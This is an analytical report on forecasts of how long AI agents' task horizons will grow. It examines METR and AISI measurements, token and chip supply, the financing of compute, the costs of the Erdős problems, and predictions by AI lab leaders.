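| 89 days | 17-fold | 122 hours | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 71 hours | End of April 2027 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 37 hours | March 2028 |

If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 24 hours, these dates would be about seven weeks earlier at the fastest rate and four months earlier at the slowest. A buyer who needs 80 percent reliability would wait longer. A 4-hour horizon would have to double 5.4 times to reach a work-month, which would take until the end of 2027 at one doubling every four months.

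The fastest rate implies a horizon of about 120 hours by December 2026. Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's far lower estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, which is close to the seven-month rate and about half of what a four-month rate implies. Todd's figure probably refers to 50 percent success, since Naam's comparisons imply benchmark horizons of only 6 to 9 hours at 80 percent. Todd derived it from scores on Anthropic's capability index, without testing models on longer tasks, so it is weak evidence that growth has slowed, but it does count against a horizon of one work-month by January.

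METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that take people far longer than those in the original set, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The full title of METR's post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

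#### Why measurements become unreliable above 16 hours

Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires tasks on which the model sometimes fails, and the best models rarely fail except on the longest tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. AISI has the same difficulty with its hacking tasks. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. With so few long tasks, one flawed or unusually easy task can move the estimate by hours.

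Even a perfect set of tasks couldn't show where growth will end. METR found that an exponential fit its early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and METR points out that small changes in the data at that stage would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

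Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, so trends that include that period may overstate how fast horizons will grow from here.

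The dates in the table also depend on conditions outside METR's data. Compute must keep growing about as fast as it did while the trend formed, spending per task must be able to rise, and the tasks must stay representative of the work being forecast.

### Twenty times the tokens, seven times the horizon

Some of the growth in horizons depends on how many tokens a tester lets each model use. AISI caps its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon in the usual way. Under the cap, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the 80 percent horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then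 exceeded both trends.

AISI later repeated the estimate with a cap of 50 million tokens, using a method that accounts for runs that the cap cuts short. It reports that the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that the trend for models released over the past year became about 60 percent steeper. That change would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

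A cap on the inference budget stops the longest tasks first, and newer models make better use of a large budget. Testers who keep the cap fixed will therefore underestimate how fast models are improving.

If a tester raises token budgets along with each new model, the measured growth in the horizon combines gains from better models with gains from larger budgets. In AISI's test, using 20 times as many tokens was enough by itself to make the horizon seven times as long. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. It also means that the number of tokens used per human hour almost tripled. Buyers can't keep paying for increases like that unless tokens get cheaper, for the reasons Ord gives in his work on hourly costs.

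The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve beyond the data, since the longest task in AISI's set takes a person about 12 hours. The estimate is also for hacking tasks, where an agent can usually tell whether an attack has worked. AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is missing or delayed.

### Test tasks and work inside the laboratories

METR's tasks are well specified and a program can score them, which is not true of most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers train heavily on the same kinds of tasks, such as hacking challenges and machine-learning problems, because they want those skills for their products. It adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or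 two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR has since added tasks, but the point about training still applies.

In the November update, METR tested this with tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

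Naam makes a more direct comparison using the labs' records of their own research. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and tool errors. Based on benchmark scores, these horizons would be 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He attributes part of the gap to how METR timed tasks, since a specialist might work up to ten times faster than the people METR paid, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

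Naam also argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This argument depends heavily on the choice of 80 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for research tasks in two length ranges. Placing each range at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the type of curve METR uses through both points gives a rough horizon for each month.

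| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, so the 80 percent horizon barely moved. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve well below two hours, where the data begin.

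On this evidence, METR's trend may describe the pace of progress on real research fairly well but greatly overstate the length of research tasks that agents can complete. OpenAI's implied 50 percent horizon of 2.2 hours is about a fifteenth of Todd's estimate. At one doubling every five months, agents would take more than a year and a half to close that gap. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users, so no single horizon describes the whole job.

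### If growth in compute slows

An extrapolation normally takes past growth in compute for granted. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens to the horizon if that growth slows, which makes theirs a forecast about inputs. They start from two observations covering roughly 2019 to 2025, that horizons grew at a constant rate and that compute for research and training did too. They then assume that the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*:

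*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Algorithms improve as developers run experiments, so *A* also depends on compute. The growth rate of *A* settles at a fixed multiple, *m*, of the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, the two effects combine into one relationship:

growth in horizon = *ε* × (1 + *m*) × growth in compute

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1 percent with the algorithms unchanged. The team estimates *ε* at about 0.45 and sets *m* to 0.95, so the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

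To test whether *ε* is constant, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed nearly the same. The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After accounting for differences between model families and tests, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in horizons, or 95 percent after also adjusting for how well the developers had matched each model's size to its data. But the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models did a little worse than the line predicted.

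The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. In it, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began takes four years, a delay of three, and one that was three years away takes twelve, a delay of nine. The delays would be longer if *ε* falls as models grow. Allowing for that decline increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

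The baseline has turned out too slow. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would give about 4.6 hours in March 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview that month. Faster growth in compute could explain this within the theory, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it found at Anthropic. That finding is about one company's benchmark scores, not time horizons, so it weakens the proportional rule but doesn't refute it.

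Whitfill and colleagues also leave out inference compute, so a developer could lengthen horizons by using more of it per task without breaking their rule. Their main model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. But the assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more chips. If AI can substitute for scarce researchers on that scale, the model no longer applies.

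### If AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, allows for AI systems speeding up AI research in its forecasts, so time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) need not grow at a constant rate. Its original model predicted when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and used METR's time horizons to estimate the compute needed to reach that point.

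By August 2026 the group had come to see this as a weak foundation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to such a coder. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially as compute rises, which can greatly change the predicted date. The group therefore added two other measures, revenue and coding "uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up engineers). It extrapolates uplift by estimating how often the amount above 1 doubles. For example, going from a factor of 2 to 5 takes two doublings, since the excess rises from 1 to 4.

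In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group roughly defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than keep the best human team without AI. They now all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

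The update uses several methods:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
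| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Several methods use figures from Anthropic, so these dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. METR estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues combine these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, close to 2^0.8. If AI's share were only 44 percent, as Tadepalli's formula implies, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.4-fold. With an 80 percent share but an overall speed-up of 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, it would be about 1.2-fold.

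The group's own model also did badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations without reaching strong conclusions. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate doesn't fix whatever the model got wrong. They also found that the February date moves later if the runs must match an estimate of AI's smaller contribution in May.

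Naam objects that forecasts of this kind rely on task lengths measured on benchmarks, which don't hold up in real work. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of tasks agents can do inside labs by more than 100-fold. His objection applies less directly to the November dates, which are mostly extrapolated from estimates of research speed. It still matters to their conclusion, because a superhuman researcher must succeed at the work itself, and in October OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

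## Chips, money and waiting time as limits

A forecast that task lengths will keep growing depends on having enough chips to run the agents. Chip supply is a capacity limit, in the sense used for the 100-dollar task. A shortage that prevents a hundredfold increase in tokens for every task worldwide might still allow one laboratory to make that increase for a few problems.

### How fast the supply of inference grows

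Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but recent growth is slower. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate, because recent chips will make up most of it. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

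Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, Jason Li found in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Li estimated this capacity by combining chip sales with an index of how well chips perform at inference.

If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it increases tenfold in about 18 months. At 2.6-fold a year, that takes about 29 months. Every task could then use ten times more tokens, but only if the number of tasks stayed the same. If the number of tasks tripled every year, tokens per task could grow only about 1.5-fold a year even at the faster rate, and a tenfold increase would take more than five years.

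### Why long tasks use up chips quickly

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla compare token supply and demand to explain why agents strain the supply of chips. They estimate how many tokens per second the world could produce if all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. Those chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

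To serve a request, a chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it reads the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory. One reading of the weights can serve hundreds of users, but each user needs a separate record, which grows with the text. Kimi K2.6's record takes about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens, so it would take about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens.

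The speed of memory is therefore often the bottleneck in writing answers. Emberson and Sevilla found that memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year across the world's chips and arithmetic 3.4-fold, which may partly explain why capacity for agents has outpaced raw compute. After adjusting their model to match 111 real test runs, they arrived at these totals:

| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
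|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical of coding agents) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. An agent that works for days tends to have a long history in its prompt, so the smallest of these totals applies to it.

Emberson and Sevilla expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, and demand to grow about tenfold. They based the demand figure mainly on tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, which had grown at that rate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because providers evidently did supply those tokens, probably by using smaller and more efficient models. Emberson and Sevilla also estimated potential demand more directly. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, those engineers would need between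 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply at the longest prompts.

Emberson and Sevilla expect that a shortage would raise the price of large models and lead everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at peak hours. Zhu found that token prices at equal capability stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026, which also fits a shortage but could have other causes.

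### From 33 million to 171 million agents

*The finances of AI*, a later Epoch AI report also by Li, counts agents instead of tokens. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. Li based the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory built into AI chips), tests of how well chips serve models, and the cost of an hour of agent work.

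By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or about 25 agent-hours per person per working day. Under the low estimate, about 32 million people could use agents at that rate, close to the world's 30 million or so software engineers. Under the high estimate, about 165 million could.

Buyers would also have to afford the agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each in a month, or $3,000 each if optimised. At $3,000 a month, 33 million agents would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, more than ten times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Unless prices fall or spending on AI grows enormously, buyers' budgets would limit the number of agents before memory did.

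### Eightfold longer tasks on 4.6 times the capacity

Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year. If token use grows as human time to the power *k*, each of the longest tasks needs 8^*k* times as many tokens, and the number of such tasks that the chips can finish in a given period changes by a factor of 4.6 / 8^*k*. The table uses the four readings of AISI's power law from the discussion of agents' costs.

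| Reading of AISI's result | *k* | Tokens per task | Longest tasks finished | Human hours of work finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 applies to human time | 0.7 | 4.3 times | 1.07 times | 8.6 times |
| Exponent of 1.0, either reading | 1.0 | 8 times | 0.58 times | 4.6 times |
| Exponent of 0.7 applies to tokens | 1.43 | 19.5 times | 0.24 times | 1.9 times |
| AISI's examples | 1.87 | 49 times | 0.09 times | 0.75 times |

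The number of the longest tasks that chips can finish falls whenever *k* is above 0.73. At *k* = 1, it falls by over 40 percent a year, reaching a fifth of its starting level after three years. But each year the longest tasks represent eight times as many hours of human work, so the total amount of work still rises 4.6-fold a year. Total work shrinks only if *k* is above 1.73, as it is in AISI's examples.

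How many of these tasks can run at once depends on how quickly people want them done. If each agent writes at the same speed as before, the chips can run 4.6 times as many agents, but each one stays busy for longer. If a buyer wants the longer task finished in the same time as the old one, each agent needs more tokens per second. The fourth column shows how the number that can run at once changes in that case.

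The table assumes that newer models need as many tokens as older ones for the same task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often need fewer, so the decline should be milder. Providers can also take capacity from short tasks, which most users would pay less for. The table therefore suggests that the longest tasks will be scarce and expensive when they first become possible, but it gives little evidence about whether they will become possible.

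### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Neither company can pay for several years of such growth out of profits.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic has paid for compute so far. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. Lenders had committed much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged.

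About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest instead of the 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

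Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The best evidence for this is the loans that Broadcom did not guarantee, because those lenders were relying on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. But these loans were only 13 percent of the chip financing. The rest depended on Broadcom, and a supplier will guarantee only so much of its customers' debt.

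Revenue growth has also helped. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, but cautions that growth may have slowed within the year.

The Information takes the opposite view for the industry as a whole and calls capital the primary bottleneck. At Nvidia's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, the capacity that McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost close to $7 trillion. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Both views can be right, because Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing borrowers and needs a small part of that sum. A shortage of finance would probably affect weaker companies first.

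Chip supply may constrain the leading companies sooner. A company that holds a tenth of the world's AI compute and quadruples its own each year, while the total grows 2.6-fold, would hold about a quarter after two years and more than a third after three. Eventually its compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

### What one laboratory can spend on a few problems

Despite these averages, a company can give a favoured group far more inference than everyone else. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of inference a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Ord assumed a software engineer costs $120 an hour, which comes to $960 for an eight-hour day.

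In October, Epoch AI estimated that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. The growth came in bursts. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as staying at around $150 a day from June into July, then climbing steeply to about $600. Willison guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so part of the climb could come from the higher price rather than from using more tokens.

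Spending can't double every month for long, because it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. If 1,000 researchers each used $7,000 a day, the bill would be $2.6 billion a year, or about 6 percent of Anthropic's annualised spending on computing. Four more doublings would use up all of that spending. List prices overstate what inference costs the company that provides it, but halving the bill would allow only one more doubling.

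#### The price of an Erdős problem

GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open mathematical conjectures with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each, and four other models solved none under the same limits. The conjectures come from *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom adapted some of the most important unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer program could verify.

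Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Spending about eleven times as much raised the share solved by about 4 percentage points, far less than the 30 points per tenfold increase in Ord's rule. The extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, so this is only a rough estimate of the slope.

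The successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. No one could have known in advance which problems to choose. The cost of failures also matters when reading the companies' own announcements. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* puts the cost of the tokens for those ten solutions at about $2,000, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many other problems it tried or what the failures cost. If successes were also 2 percent of OpenAI's spending, it would have spent about $100,000 in total.

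Even that would be small for a leading laboratory. Epoch AI's entire $220,000 campaign cost about as much as Anthropic spent on computing every three minutes that quarter. Such a laboratory could spend a thousand times more on these problems without straining its capacity, if it thought the proofs were worth the money.

The failures don't show a plateau in what AI can solve either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI's spending on those proofs is unknown, so they can't be used to extend the cost curve.

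### Waiting time

Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours and cost about $16 per hour on average, with hourly costs ranging only from about $9 to $22. At $16 an hour, a single attempt would take 26 days to cost $10,000 and about seven years to cost $1 million. Spending much more on a problem within a reasonable time therefore requires running many agents at once.

Part of that time went on satisfying the proof checker, which can take far more work than the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to verify. A mathematician who could accept an ordinary written proof might get an answer sooner.

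Other long tasks may take just as long. Suppose a task that takes a person a 40-hour week needs a billion tokens, as in AISI's examples. If the agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, the ratio Emberson and Sevilla use for typical coding agents, it writes about 38 million tokens. That takes almost 13 days at 35 tokens a second, which they treat as the slowest acceptable speed, and more than a week at 60. If the same task needs only 40 million tokens, as it does when *k* = 1, the agent finishes in about 12 hours at 35 tokens a second.

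#### What parallel agents can shorten

Running independent attempts side by side saves time when luck determines how long each one takes. Astra disproved one of the Erdős conjectures in all six of its attempts, which took 5 to 19 hours and averaged about 11. Starting all six together and stopping when the first one finished would have produced the answer in 5 hours, about half the average time. If each attempt spent money at a steady rate, this would have cost about $430, or 2.7 times the $159 average for a single attempt.

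A single piece of work is harder to speed up, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. If a fraction *q* of the work has to happen in order and *n* agents can share the rest perfectly, the time falls from *T* to

*T* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) / *n*)

Under Amdahl's law, the steps of a job that must happen in order limit how much time extra agents can save. If a quarter of a 26-day job has to happen in order, ten agents finish it in about eight and a half days, and a thousand agents still need six and a half. Real agents would do worse because coordinating also takes time and tokens.

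Waiting also slows the research that improves these methods. To find out whether a new method for month-long reasoning works, a developer has to run it for a month. More chips would let the developer test many versions at once, but a version that builds on earlier results has to wait for them. Ten rounds of month-long tests, each building on the last, would take ten months, while ten rounds of one-hour tests could fit into two working days.

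Shorter tests only partly solve the problem of long experiments. A method that looks better after a day may not be better after a month, just as some of Khatri and colleagues' training recipes changed rank at larger scale. The bottleneck Noam Brown expects would also get worse as the methods improved, because the longer models can usefully reason, the longer the next experiment takes.

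## What laboratory leaders have predicted

Leaders of AI companies can see training curves, unreleased models and budgets that outsiders can't. They also raise money, sell tokens and lobby governments, and their predictions can help them do all three. Their statements about how much more inference-time scaling can deliver concern different quantities, and several can be checked against later results.

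### Amodei on the early part of the curve

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that he expected reasoning training to bring large gains quickly because companies were still spending very little on it. Going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", and companies were racing to scale their spending up to "hundreds of millions and billions".

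At the pace Epoch AI inferred from o1 and o3, tenfold every four months, a developer would go from spending $1 million to spending $1 billion in a year. The room for growth Amodei described would then run out around the start of 2026. He called the situation a "crossover point". Epoch AI's convergence forecast, published four months later, starts from the same premise.

He also gave a reason to expect progress on a fixed budget. In his illustration of scaling laws, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent, a gain of 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At those rates, a developer with flat spending would still gain about 12 points a year.

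Amodei published no training curve. A model that stalled as spending rose from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars would have been evidence against his forecast, but only a laboratory could have seen that directly. The public record fits his forecast so far. By July 2025 xAI claimed to be using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and the best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising in September 2026.

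His bolder forecast in that essay has done less well. He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and need millions of chips. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so the forecast can now come true only in 2027.

Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The claim that the curve was early and steep supported his argument, because it explained how DeepSeek could match o1 without having caught up with American companies in general.

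### Altman's logarithm and the value of each step

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

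Ord would accept the logarithmic relationship, since he found the same one in OpenAI's charts. The two men disagree about how much each step is worth. In the invented example below, each row is one step up in intelligence and costs ten times as much as the row above. The other columns show three ways the value might grow.

| Cost | Value rises by $100 per step | Value rises fivefold per step | Value doubles, then rises fourfold, eightfold and so on |
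|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | $200 | $500 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $2,500 | $800 |
| $1,000 | $400 | $12,500 | $6,400 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $62,500 | $102,400 |

If value grows linearly, the buyer should stop at $100. This resembles the earlier 100-dollar task, where extra compute could only raise the chance of winning a fixed prize. If value grows fivefold per step, the buyer should stop at $1 million, so even exponential growth in value leaves a cost limit when it is less than tenfold per step. The next step is always worth its cost only in the last column, which is Altman's case.

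Falling prices also move the limit. If costs fall tenfold a year, a buyer with a fixed budget gains one step every year. Altman's tenfold rate is within the range of later estimates of how fast the cost of a given test score falls, but his example doesn't support it well. He said the price per token fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is around 50-fold a year. For almost the same period, Amodei reported a tenfold price drop between GPT-4 and a better Anthropic model, or about sixfold a year.

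#### Testing the premise with revenue

Altman gave no data for the claim about value. Revenue is a rough measure of value, since it reflects what customers will pay. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Epoch AI's index rose by about 12 points a year in the first part of that period and 16 points a year afterwards. In both cases, revenue grew about 14 percent for each point on the index.

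That is exponential rather than super-exponential growth, because the percentage didn't rise with each point. Two periods are too few to settle the matter, though. Revenue also depends on how many people have heard of a product, and it leaves out the value customers keep for themselves.

However, Altman's conclusion about investment requires only that value grow faster than spending, which is a weaker condition than his premise. So far it has done so. Revenue was growing about eightfold a year while Anthropic's spending on compute grew fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. Revenue can't keep growing that fast for long. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was $105 billion in August 2026, and three more years of eightfold growth would bring it to about $54 trillion, nearly half of the world's present output.

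Human wages also cap the value of work that people can already do, so Altman's argument depends on work that people can't do, or can't do in time. Brown's example is new life-saving drugs. Such work may be worth a great deal of money, but it makes up little of what AI companies sell today.

Altman's first observation was that developers could spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get continuous gains. On HealthBench Hard, however, using 625 times more tokens barely improved one model's score. This plateau doesn't refute Altman, who was describing training, data and inference together, but it does rule out buying every improvement with inference alone.

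Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the company's conference in March 2025 that reasoning and agents had raised the computation the industry needed to easily 100 times what it had expected a year earlier. Idle chips would be evidence against this claim, and Emberson and Sevilla's estimate that token demand is growing about three times as fast as supply supports it. Nvidia profits from heavy demand whether or not returns are holding up, and the demand doesn't show that they are, because log-linear returns also lead people to buy a great many tokens.

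### Sutskever on a hundredfold more scale

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to research. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything.

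Sutskever was talking about training inputs in general. He said that pre-training will run out of data and that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for "a relatively small amount of learning" per attempt, which is close to Ord's explanation for the poor returns from reinforcement learning. Sutskever also said that companies now spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, but he based this on what people were saying on Twitter.

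Sutskever's evidence came mostly from experience with the models. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He suspected that companies design their training tasks with public tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who did well after 100 hours. He thought the models' economic impact was "dramatically behind" their test scores, which bears on Altman's premise because a gain in measured intelligence may be worth less than an equal gain in actual intelligence.

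One remedy Sutskever proposed is a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt whether it is going well. Without one, a model that takes thousands of steps learns nothing until its final answer is graded. A good value function would let developers get more from each attempt, which might make reasoning training cheaper. Sutskever expected it to speed up learning but not to make anything possible that wasn't already.

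A hundredfold larger run with unchanged methods would test his claim. At fourfold growth a year, developers wouldn't reach that scale until early 2029, and they will change their methods in the meantime. Revenue has grown severalfold since he spoke, which weakens his point about economic impact. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which fits his emphasis on research, although METR thinks AI systems now contribute much of that research.

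Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a milder version of this view. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes him as saying that human-level AI may need one or two more big innovations.

Sutskever would benefit if his prediction proved right. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), his company has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories spend. It therefore can't win a competition decided by scale.

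### Brown on models that reason for weeks

Noam Brown has made the most specific predictions about inference. In June 2025 the hosts of Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* asked him what the cause would be if inference scaling stalled by 2030. He expected models to go from reasoning for three minutes to three hours, then three days, then three weeks. He called cost a "soft barrier" and named waiting time as the other limit.

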